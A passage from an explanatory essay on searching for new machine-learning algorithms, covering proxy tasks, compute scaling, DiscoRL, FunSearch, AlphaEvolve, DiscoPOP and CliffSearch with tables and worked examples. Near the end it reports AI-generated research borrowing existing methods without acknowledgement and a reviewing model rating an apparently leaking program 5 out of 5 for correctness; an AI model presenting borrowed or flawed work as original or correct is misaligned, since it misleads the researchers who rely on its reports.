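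A proxy that works in one search space may not work in another. Some proxies score a network without training it. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) tested a range of these in two standard search spaces. All did much worse in the larger space, and four went from a positive to a negative correlation with true accuracy, so they would have favoured bad networks. *Generic Neural Architecture Search via Regression* (2021) had more success by searching for the proxy task itself. A proxy tuned in one space generally worked well in others, and in a space of language models the tuned proxy reached a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a measurement after three passes of real training. But tuning a proxy requires candidates whose true performance is already known. For learning algorithms these are mostly existing methods, so the tuned proxy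 may not work for new ones.

The size of the gap between test and target matters too. *NASTransfer* (2020) found that the choice of small proxy dataset did not affect which search method did best on the usual version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, but did affect it on a far larger version with about 22,000. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten types of network and found that the best one changed with scale.

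In all these studies, the candidates are neural networks trained by a standard method. Programs in an open search space differ far more from each other, and comparable ranking data for them are scarce. *AutoML-Zero* offers a small piece of evidence. Real and Liang varied the images used during the search and then tested the best programs on CIFAR-10 pairs that the search had not used:

| Images used in the search | Runs that beat a neural network |
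|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 13% |
| Half CIFAR-10, half handwritten digits | 27% |
| Handwritten digits only | 0% |

Each row covers 30 runs, so the difference between 13% and 27% could be chance, but the drop from 27% to zero probably isn't. Adding digits to photographs may have helped, but digits were a poor substitute for photographs. DiscoRL's learning rule was also weak when it was trained only on toy worlds.

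### What better testing can fix

Selection from noise is the easiest of these problems to correct. Real and Liang took the best program from each of 20 runs and compared these programs on 9 pairs of classes set aside for the purpose. With 20 candidates, luck inflates the winner's score by about two standard deviations at most, instead of seven, and a final test on fresh images removes that inflation. But reserved tasks become search tasks if the search keeps using them to make decisions. They also cannot reveal a problem they share with the search tasks, such as being too small.

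Varied tasks reduce accidental fit if they differ in the property that a program might fit by accident. A few tasks with 256 features might have exposed a learning rate that works only for 16 features, but a hundred more image pairs with 16 features each would not have. *AutoML-Zero*'s main search used tasks with 8, 16 and 256 features, but each process used only one of these sizes. A program or its descendants were therefore tested on another size only if they moved to a different process.

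The search that found Lion tested candidates in stages to catch optimizers that worked only on small tasks. Staging makes realistic tests practical by reducing the computing time they need. Suppose that a search tests a million candidates for one second each, the best thousand for 1,000 seconds each, and the best one for a million seconds. The total is three million seconds, while testing every candidate at full length would take $10^{12}$. But the later stages can't recover a candidate that the first stage rejected. Reserving 100 of the thousand places for candidates drawn at random would give any particular reject only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the second stage.

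Cutting training runs short makes tests quicker but can reverse a ranking, so a search that judges optimizers early could discard the one that would eventually perform best. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Muon was the best optimizer in their shorter runs, but Soap and Kron overtook it when the models trained on eight times the usual amount of data.

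Testing each candidate at several sizes and extending the trend could keep a search from discarding an algorithm that does poorly in small tests but improves with scale. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) recommends judging architectures by how they scale instead of by their performance at one size. Suppose a candidate's compute-equivalent gain is 0.8 in a small test and 1.0 with 100 times as much computation. If the gain keeps growing by a factor of 1.25 with each 100-fold increase, it will reach about 1.56 after another 10,000-fold increase. But if measurement error has inflated that factor and the true value is 1.1, the gain will only reach 1.21.

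Trends can also change. Muon, for example, was predicted to lose its lead by 7 billion weights but still had one at 72 billion. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of such extrapolations, warns that they depend on the data, the architecture and the training settings, and that the best settings change with scale. Only 13 of the 51 papers it covers trained models with more than 2 billion weights.

Extrapolation also takes several training runs per candidate, and the largest run takes far more compute than the original test. A large search can therefore extrapolate only for candidates that have already done well in the low-compute tests, which usually excludes an algorithm that starts out worse than the other candidates.

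## Would more compute produce new learning algorithms?

A search with more compute could score more programs, test each one for longer, or both. Real and Liang checked that their improvements to the evolutionary method helped at several sizes of search. They reasoned that a computation that seems large today will seem small in a few years, and that ideas that cannot use the extra compute will not last. They hoped that removing human bias from the search space would eventually lead to new concepts in machine learning.

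### The case for scale

The general argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin, and he attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing budget as fixed can make progress only by building in human knowledge, and a few years later simpler methods that use far more compute outperform theirs. In chess, for example, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

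Hand-picked primitives, fixed program formats and good starting programs all build human knowledge into a search. If Sutton is right, they help today, but searches without them will eventually perform better.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes a research programme to build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much as possible by itself. Most researchers, he writes, instead look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will later fit them together. Clune's algorithm would have to learn network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which learning takes place. He considers generating environments the hardest of the three and the least studied.

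Clune has two main reasons to expect success. First, computer vision researchers began by programming everything by hand, then combined hand-designed features with learning, and from about 2012 learned the whole system from data. He expects the same shift in the machinery of learning itself. Second, biological evolution has already produced human intelligence from simple replicators. He thinks automated search is more likely than manual design to reach general AI first, though he is very uncertain.

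Neither reason helps much in estimating how much computation the search would need. Clune concedes that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how to get the same result with far less. The trend in computer vision is also weaker evidence than it looks, because although learned features replaced hand-designed ones, the systems learned them by gradient descent, an algorithm that people had designed.

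### What growing compute buys

In a blind search, each additional instruction multiplies the work by about 58,000. Suppose that the compute available to a search grows fivefold every year, roughly as fast as the compute behind the largest AI training runs has grown. The wait for one more instruction is then

$$\frac{\ln 58{,}000}{\ln 5} \approx 6.8 \text{ years}.$$

Counting only the instructions that *AutoML-Zero* allows gives an average of about 7,200 per line and cuts the wait for one more instruction to 5.5 years. But much of the fivefold growth comes from larger budgets, while Sutton's argument relies on falling costs. If the cost of computation halves every two years and the budget stays the same, the wait is about 32 years.

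Chess search also grows exponentially, but adding compute still worked there because the growth factor is small. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a good search can skip so many of them that looking one move further ahead takes only about six times the work. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers that increase in little more than a year. Sutton's lesson therefore applies to program search only if something reduces the factor of 58,000 to a similar size.

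Evolution can do this when partial solutions score better than none. Suppose that an algorithm needs 14 particular instructions, and that they help only in groups of $k$, so that the score rises each time a group is complete. Evolution can keep each finished group, so it needs about $\frac{14}{k} \times 58{,}000^k$ tries:

| Instructions that help only together | Tries needed for all 14 |
|---|---|
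| 1 | $8 \times 10^5$ |
| 2 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 7 | $4 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 14 | $5 \times 10^{66}$ |

These figures are too high, because many versions of each group would work equally well. Still, the number of programs a search must try depends almost entirely on the size of the largest group and hardly at all on the length of the program. A search that tries $10^{12}$ programs, as one *AutoML-Zero* experiment did, could find the pairs but not a group of three, which takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ tries. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest group that evolution can find at once grows by one instruction about every seven years.

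The regression experiments in *AutoML-Zero* are consistent with this. Handling a constant made acceptable programs 100,000 times rarer, and random search would need about seven years of compute growing fivefold a year to make up the difference. The work evolution needed rose only about 20-fold, which is about two years of the same growth. Real and Liang likewise attribute evolution's advantage over random search to stepping stones.

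More compute helps most with algorithms that a search can reach through a series of small improvements. Even known algorithms contain some instructions that are useless without another, and nobody knows how many instructions a search would have to add at once to reach an undiscovered algorithm. More compute should be enough if the search can add them a few at a time, but if the next new principle needs ten at once, the search won't find it at any plausible rate of growth in compute.

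Rerunning *AutoML-Zero* with a thousand times the compute would directly test whether more compute produces new learning algorithms. The search for Lion instead tested far fewer programs, each for longer. The closest evidence is Real and Liang's comparison of 10, 100 and 1,000 processes, in which larger searches succeeded more often. But success meant beating a familiar kind of network, so the comparison shows only that more compute makes rediscovery more reliable.

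### Learning what to predict

The best evidence for scale comes from reinforcement learning, from two DeepMind projects that replaced program search with gradients.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a value function, which predicts future reward. Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of a corridor and each step of delay makes it worth 10% less. The last square before the reward has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. An agent can learn these values by bootstrapping, which means correcting each prediction towards the one that follows it. People invented both the value function and bootstrapping.

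Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to discover a substitute for both. Their agent produces action probabilities $\pi$ and a list $y$ of 30 numbers that have no preset meaning. A second network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is the learning rule. It reads a record of the agent's rewards, the probabilities of the actions it chose, and its values of $y$. For each step it returns a number $\hat\pi$, which determines how much more or less likely the chosen action should become, and a target $\hat y$ for the 30 numbers. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

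$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_\theta D(y, \hat y),$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ the situation, $D$ the mismatch between $y$ and its target, and $\alpha$ a constant. LPG never sees the screen or the list of possible actions, so the same rule can train agents for completely different games.

At first the 30 numbers are useless. They affect behaviour only if LPG uses them to set $\hat\pi$, and using them doesn't help until they carry useful information. Program search needs a lot of compute to find combinations like this, in which neither part helps without the other. LPG's training was indeed unstable, and the team had to add several stabilising terms to make it work.

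After training in 15 kinds of toy environment, mostly small grids with objects to collect, LPG did better there than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm. A version trained with an ordinary value function in place of the free predictions did much worse than LPG. LPG had rediscovered the value function in a richer form. A small network could recover the true values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from a conventional value function. It could also recover values for other rates of discounting delayed rewards, which a single conventional value does not contain.

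LPG also worked on Atari video games, which were not part of its training. Its agents beat human players on 14 games but did worse than A2C overall. The number of games on which they beat humans rose quickly as the team added toy environments to the training set, which suggested that training on many more environments might produce a competitive rule.

### DiscoRL

Five years later, DeepMind tried this at a much larger scale. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented DiscoRL. Its agents again make predictions without preset meaning, and a "meta-network" sets the targets for these predictions and for the policy. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, learn by this rule, and an outer loop adjusts the meta-network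 to improve their performance.

The outer loop uses a meta-gradient, which measures how a small change in the learning rule would affect an agent after several updates. For example, suppose a weight starts at 0, its correct value is 5, and the rule is $w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(5 - w)$. After two updates the error is $5(1-\eta)^2$, or 4.05 for $\eta = 0.1$. Its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is $-10(1-\eta) = -9$, so raising $\eta$ by 0.01 should lower the error by about 0.09. The outer loop can therefore improve the rule without trying other values of $\eta$.

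DiscoRL does the same for every weight in the meta-network at once. A program search finds helpful changes by trial and error, while a meta-gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight, so the outer loop can learn a great deal from few agents. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a later experiment with the same method, reports that the Disco57 rule reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in all. Each agent's lifetime was between 20 and 200 million steps, so this is at most about 1,700 complete lifetimes. A single search for Lion trained more than ten times that many programs.

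The team carried the derivative through only 20 updates at a time, because longer chains need too much memory. An agent makes far more updates than that in its lifetime, so the meta-gradient contains little direct information about benefits that appear much later, and the 20-update window is in effect another proxy task.

Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 cores, or about 1,400 chip-days at two cores per chip. The search for Lion took about 3,000 chip-days on the previous generation of chips, which had less than half the peak speed, so the two projects used similar amounts of compute. Whatever DiscoRL achieved beyond Lion therefore did not come from using far more compute.

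*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari and outperformed earlier human-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1 for each game. The agents' lead over random play was therefore typically about 14 times the human's. But the outer loop had trained the rule on these same 57 games, so the rule had already adapted to them even though the agents were new.

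The transfer tests are more informative. Oh and colleagues used Disco57, without further changes, to train agents in ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 three-dimensional tasks). They then added these environments to the training set and produced a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules in three environments that they hadn't used to discover either one: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods across these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery. Chalmers's rules and *AutoML-Zero*'s programs never passed a test this broad.

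Some of the free predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's policy would soon be. An ordinary value function does not represent these separately, so DiscoRL seems to have departed further from textbook methods than LPG did.

### Is compute the scarce ingredient?

Oh and colleagues found that the rule improved with the amount of experience and with the number, variety and complexity of the environments. Compute can supply the experience, but people designed the environments. Disco103 used nearly twice as many environments and nearly twice as much compute as Disco57, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the environments from that of compute.

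Two variants of DiscoRL help show what mattered. A rule discovered in toy grid worlds instead of Atari games did worse on Atari, so simple worlds were a poor substitute for rich ones. Removing the human-designed value function, which DiscoRL keeps alongside its free predictions, also made the rule worse. This is compatible with the LPG result, where the version with a human-designed value function lost, because that version had no free predictions. Together, the two results suggest that free predictions are valuable and that human knowledge still helps even at DiscoRL's scale. If Sutton is right, this help will eventually become unnecessary, but it had not by 2025.

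If environments are the bottleneck, a computer might generate them, as Clune proposed. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested this in November 2026 using random neural networks as games. In each game, one network determines how a list of 32 numbers changes in response to the player's actions, and others determine the reward. He kept only games in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple fixed patterns of play, and trained a DiscoRL-style rule, GREMLIN, on 16 of them.

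The trained rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the evaluation, including six that people had designed. Random games can therefore teach a rule something general about learning. It was still weak. The table gives average scores on the human-designed games after 4 million steps, with DQN, a well-known algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015, for comparison:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
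|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN performed worse than DQN on all six. It trained for about 225 million steps, far less than DiscoRL, and Gaspard ran discovery only once, so the experiment cannot show whether more compute would close the gap.

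Disco103 scored lower than DQN on four of the six games. The agents were small and received the contents of the console's memory instead of images, and each game's average came from only five agents. The result does not refute the *Nature* paper, which used large networks and much longer training. But a rule that leads on benchmarks can apparently do worse than a much older algorithm under other conditions.

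Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion by examining how Disco103 works. The rule has a memory that persists from one update to the next, and nobody had established what it does. In Catch, a simple game in which the player catches a falling object, the rule learned well even when rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, the rule failed with smaller-than-normal rewards. The outer loop had evidently found its own way to handle small rewards.

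Luo also reversed the game's controls partway through training. In the first comparison, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, but DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, which the reversal had made misleading. With equal storage, DQN did slightly better, so Disco103's apparent advantage came from the difference in storage rather than from the discovered rule.

Cooperation is a harder test of Disco103's generality because all its training environments had a single learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained by Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and blocked each other less often.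 In a navigation task, Disco103 was behind MAPPO in short runs but overtook it in runs eight times as long. The two systems differ in more than their learning rules, although Luo and Li ran controls for several of the differences. Disco103's rule seems to work on at least some problems unlike those it was trained on.

### Does a trained network answer the question?

DiscoRL's rule is clearly a learning algorithm, since it runs like any other program and the team has released it for others to use. Nobody wrote it, and it competes with the best that people have written. Its search left the meaning of the predictions undecided, which made it more open than Lion's in one important way. Anyone who mainly wants to know whether machines can find better ways to learn has good reason to count it as a new one.

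DiscoRL is much weaker evidence for program search. Its outer loop is gradient descent, which can only adjust the weights of a network whose architecture people chose. It cannot add a loop, a new kind of memory or a different model. The meta-gradient also depends on small changes to the rule having small effects, while changing one instruction in a program can break it. DiscoRL avoided the factor of 58,000 by searching over weights instead of programs, where that factor applies. More compute can therefore keep improving rules like DiscoRL's without bringing a search over programs any closer to a new algorithm.

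A network is also much harder to grade for novelty than a formula. Real and Liang point out that a symbolic rule can be easier to interpret and transfer than a set of learned numbers. Luo needed a long series of interventions to learn what one part of Disco103 does. Its unusual predictions may well be a new component, and the comparison in LPG shows that free predictions can help a great deal, but settling the matter would require extracting the mechanism and showing that it improves a different algorithm. Lu and colleagues extracted the mechanism for Discovered Policy Optimisation, whose network had learned a single function. Extracting one from Disco103 would be far harder, because it sets targets for a policy and hundreds of predictions and carries a memory between updates. Without that extraction, DiscoRL counts as a variant, though it has a better claim to a higher grade than Lion does.

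## Do language models supply the knowledge that blind search lacked?

DiscoRL searches over the weights of a network instead of over programs. A search that uses a language model can still work on programs, because the model proposes edits that usually make sense, while random mutations mostly break the program. The model's training on published code and research provides the kind of prior that Levin's search lacks, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a discovered algorithm is new.

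### How an edit replaces a mutation

Google DeepMind presented FunSearch in 2023 and tried it on the cap set problem, a puzzle from pure mathematics. Take a grid with three positions (0, 1 and 2) along each of $n$ directions. The task is to choose as many points as possible so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, FunSearch does not look for the points directly. The language model writes a priority function, which scores every point. A fixed program then goes through the points from the highest score to the lowest and keeps each one that does not complete a line. A very simple priority function would be:

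```
def priority(point):
    return 0 if 2 in point else 1
```

In two dimensions this selects (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is the best possible result. In eight dimensions it selects 256 points, far short of the 496 that mathematicians had reached. FunSearch found a function that gives 512.

Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses the same basic loop on whole files of code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

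1. People supply instructions, a first working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores a candidate.
2. The system stores programs and their scores in a database.
3. It picks some of the stored programs and puts them into a prompt.
4. A language model proposes a change to the code.
5. The evaluator runs the new program. If it works and ranks well, it goes into the database.

The database often consists of separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not take over all of them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) likens the model's role to mutation. But unlike the random mutations in *AutoML-Zero*, a single edit by a language model can create a variable, update it and use it. The model can therefore add several instructions that help only together, which blind evolution rarely does.

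Even if a prior narrows each line of a 14-line program to ten plausible instructions, the search still needs about $10^{14}$ trials. Searches with language models score far fewer candidates. FunSearch used millions of samples, and DeepMind says AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

FunSearch also provides rough evidence that the model's knowledge matters. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that the team could not find the same admissible sets, which are building blocks for large cap sets, when it used a genetic algorithm with random mutations. A different language model also failed, so the method's success depends on which model it uses. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record cap set, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026).

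People are still part of the process. One FunSearch researcher told *AI Finds A Way* that studying the programs had revealed symmetries, which the team then used to restrict the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out how to pose problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions.

### DiscoPOP

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and Holt, 2024) was an early attempt to find a learning algorithm this way. Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. For each pair, let $x$ measure how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the other one since training began. The standard method, DPO (direct preference optimization), minimises the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-x})$, which falls as $x$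 rises.

The team repeatedly asked a language model to write a new loss function in code, trained a model with it, and reported the score back. Their best find, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic loss with the exponential loss $e^{-x}$:

$$f(x) = (1 - s)\,\ln(1 + e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/0.05}}.$$

| $x$ | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (DPO) | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
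| DiscoPOP | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

DiscoPOP's loss rises with $x$ around $x = 0$, where every pair starts, so the first steps of training push the model slightly towards the answer that people rejected. A person would be unlikely to design this on purpose. Lu and colleagues nevertheless reported state-of-the-art performance for 2024, including on tasks held out from the search. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP's search scored candidates directly on the final task, which avoids the risks of a small proxy. Both losses in the blend are standard, so DiscoPOP is a variant on the four-grade scale, though an odd one.

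### What the model needs to start from

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, by Alexander Goldie and colleagues, compared language models with other ways of discovering parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The alternatives included training a neural network to act as the missing part, as in DiscoRL, and fitting a readable formula to such a network. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received an existing algorithm to improve and the scores of its earlier proposals. Language-model searches like this typically test tens of algorithms, while Lion's search trained tens of thousands.

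| Part to discover | Starting point | What the language model achieved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's limit on policy changes | PPO | Worse than a trained network on the search tasks, best on new ones |
| Optimizer with a few simple inputs | Gradient descent | Best on both |
| Optimizer with about 20 inputs | Gradient descent | Failed |
| Similar optimizer, compared with a network that has memory | Adam | Better than the network on new tasks |
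| Learned Policy Gradient | None available | Not attempted |

However, the algorithms that replaced PPO's limit worked well on new tasks partly because they stayed close to PPO. In the fourth row, the model proposed the winning optimizer early on, and it was "very similar to Adam", the older form of AdamW. Later optimizers that used more of the inputs performed much worse. The model's optimizers also used a learning rate that people had tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment.

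The search in the third row failed with extra inputs that included unusual quantities, such as how inactive a neuron had become. Goldie and colleagues explained each input in the prompt, but many of the proposed programs still crashed, and the rest could not make good use of the inputs. The training data covers gradient descent well but not these inputs, so this failure is what we would expect if the model's prior favored familiar programs. However, each search ran only once, and o3-mini is weak by 2026 standards, so a newer model might handle the inputs.

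### Algorithms for games with hidden information

The most careful study of a learning algorithm from AlphaEvolve is *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which concerns games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards. The study starts from a family of methods called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A CFR program plays against itself many times. In each situation it keeps a running total of regret for every action, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's current mix of actions. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. With regrets of 6, 2 and −4, it plays the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies it used over all rounds.

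The DeepMind team let the search change three pieces of code that control how regret accumulates, how regret determines the next strategy, and how the average strategy is computed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote this code, starting from CFR+, a 2014 version of counterfactual regret minimization. The team scored each rewrite by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games. Exploitability measures how much players could gain by switching to their best reply.

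The result, VAD-CFR, then faced seven human-designed methods on those four games and 14 others. It ranked in the top three on all 18 and had the lowest exploitability on 15. Li and colleagues next removed its parts to see which mattered. The table converts their logarithmic scores into multiples of VAD-CFR's own exploitability, so a higher number means that the removal did more harm:

| Part removed | Training games | Test games |
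|---|---|---|
| Tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.1 |
| Boost to new positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction of the next regret | 11 million | 8 |
| Separate discounts for positive and negative regret | 16,000 | 12 |
| Delay before averaging begins | 180,000 | 100 |
| All secondary parts at once | 6 | 0.76 |

The first two parts, which include the volatility tracking that the algorithm is named for, helped on the training games but did much less elsewhere. The last row shows WOP-CFR, a simplified version with only the three parts that mattered most. It was about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the test games. However, people simplified the algorithm after looking at results on those games, so the games no longer count as unseen for WOP-CFR.

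All three surviving parts have close precedents. The search started from CFR+, which already had an option to delay averaging, as described in Oskari Tammelin's 2014 paper. VAD-CFR waits 500 rounds before it starts averaging, exactly half the length of the test, so this number may suit the test more than the games. A run that stopped at round 400 would have no average strategy.

The discounts resemble DCFR, a method that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019. In round $t$, WOP-CFR multiplies an old negative regret by

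$$\frac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1} + 1},$$

which is 0.39 in round 100. DCFR's recommended setting replaces the exponent −0.1 with 0 and so multiplies by 0.5. For positive regrets the two methods use the same exponent, 1.5. The prediction step follows a third method, PCFR+, from 2021. WOP-CFR is therefore a variant, and a good one, that combines three known improvements with new constants.

A second search looked for a way to choose which opponents to train against when each player has a growing collection of strategies. Here too, people reduced the search's result to a simpler method, PM-PSRO. It subtracts the collection's average payoff from each strategy's payoff, counting every strategy equally no matter how often the player currently uses it. Payoffs of 3, 1 and −1, for example, become 2, 0 and −2. PM-PSRO beat every older method tested on thousands of randomly generated games. These results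 are better evidence of generality than those on the card and dice games, many of which are larger versions of the training games. The same averaging step appears in 2008 work on evolutionary game theory.

Li and colleagues ran one AlphaEvolve search for each problem, so nobody knows how reliably it finds such methods. They recommend using language models to generate proposals and having people decide which parts to keep.

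### Banning the textbook answers

If a model tends to repeat known methods, researchers can forbid them. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) did this in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. Their instructions ruled out two central ideas of modern reinforcement learning: actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a value function, and any form of bootstrapping.

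The search evolved the code that turns an agent's experience into a loss function. In 65% of cases, the language model rewrote one whole component of a program. In the rest, it combined two parent programs. The search chose the second parent based on both its score and how much its code differed from the first parent's, to avoid combining near-copies. It used these larger changes instead of small random edits because early candidates had structural faults that small edits could not repair.

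The team trained every candidate five times in each of five environments, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors. They ran four searches of ten generations each, two with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best programs from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, while those from Claude scored 0.37 to 0.47, and the team dropped the Claude programs. The choice of model made a large difference, as it had for FunSearch.

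The better-performing of the two final algorithms, CG-FPD, learns to predict what each action will lead to. It plans a few steps ahead with these predictions and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The table compares it with PPO and with SAC, a strong actor-critic method for continuous movements:

| Environment | Used in the search? | CG-FPD | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | yes | −106 | −128 | – |
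| LunarLander | yes | 241 | 247 | – |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 2,408 | 1,579 | 4,989 |
| Swimmer | no | 248 | 95 | 88 |
| Walker2d | no | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 |

Across the ten test environments, CG-FPD beat PPO on four, lost on four and tied on two. SAC beat CG-FPD on four of the six environments where both could run. These figures use the peak performance in each training run, and CG-FPD's performance often dropped afterwards.

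Matching PPO without value functions is an achievement. Banning them also did not seem to hurt CG-FPD's performance. When the team added a bootstrapped value estimate to it, its best scores fell in all three reported environments, though training became steadier.

The ban was less effective at forcing invention. It ruled out the most familiar method, but the model used another known one. Researchers have trained agents by planning with learned predictions for decades, and CG-FPD is a variant of that approach. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that both algorithms recombine existing mechanisms and are not "fundamentally new update forms". They attribute this to the structure of the search space and the limits of the language model.

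### Asking another model whether an idea is original

*CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) builds a novelty check into the search loop. Language models select parent programs, combine them, mutate them and rate each result for correctness and originality. A program can become a parent only if it passes both tests and scores above the median.

Their optimizer study trained a small network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. It started from Muon, Adam and AdamW, and each of the four runs produced 32 programs over the initial population and three further generations. The runs differed in how detailed the agents' instructions were and in whether candidates had to include a written theory. Adam had a validation loss of 2.44, and the best new programs that passed the review scored as follows (lower is better):

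| Instructions | Code and theory | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Detailed | 2.87 | 3.76 |

Neither run with detailed instructions found a valid optimizer that beat Adam. The reviewer in these runs checked ideas against earlier work more strictly and rejected some programs with a lower loss because they were too close to known methods. All four winners build on Muon. The best combines it with step-size control similar to that of Sophia, an existing optimizer.

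We can learn little about optimization even from the successes. The team did not tune the learning rate or other settings for each optimizer. The benchmark builds on the public nanoGPT code, which reaches a loss of about 1.47 on the same text with AdamW and nanoGPT's own settings, better than all four discovered optimizers. Guessing uniformly among the text's 65 characters gives a loss of 4.17, so an optimizer that reaches 3.76 has barely helped the network predict unseen text.

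A result from the same paper shows how a model's review can fail. A search for better connections between a network's layers produced a program with a loss of 0.00733. To reach that loss, the network would have to give the correct next character a probability of about 99% on average, in text it had never seen. Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable English is imply a loss at least 50 times higher. The program most likely lets the network see the characters it is supposed to predict. The reviewing model gave the program 5 out of 5 for correctness, and Mroueh and colleagues present it as one of their most important discoveries.

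### Recall, recombination or invention?

*AutoML-Zero* could not have copied gradient descent, because its random mutations contained no knowledge of it. When a language model writes down a known method, there is usually no way to tell whether it worked the method out or remembered it, so its rediscoveries are much weaker evidence of inventive ability than those made by random mutation. Even an algorithm that appears new may come from a paper that the researchers running the search have not read.

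For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi had 13 experts check 50 AI-generated research documents for overlap with earlier work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing methods or borrowed substantially from them without acknowledgement. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly because the old ideas were expressed in new text. The percentage may not carry over to algorithms found by search, since the documents were research proposals and papers rather than programs. But a search that rewards performance doesn't penalize copied methods, and it favors copies of good ones.

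*CliffSearch* includes a more detailed audit of this kind. After a search for connections between layers, the team compared the results with the literature, which the agents could not look up during the run. They judged some ideas to be close to published methods, others to be known mechanisms moved to a new place, and a few to be stronger candidates for novelty. Without access to the model's training data, such an audit can show that two ideas are similar but not that one came from the other.

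Muon shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. Zimmer and colleagues' AI agent improved Muon by rescaling its running average, as did three independent papers and the later *OPTScientist*. The agent may have remembered the idea, found it in its literature search, or reached it as a natural next step. The match with human work suggests that rescaling was fairly obvious to try. People had also pointed the agent towards Muon through its task, and *OPTScientist* through its programming language.

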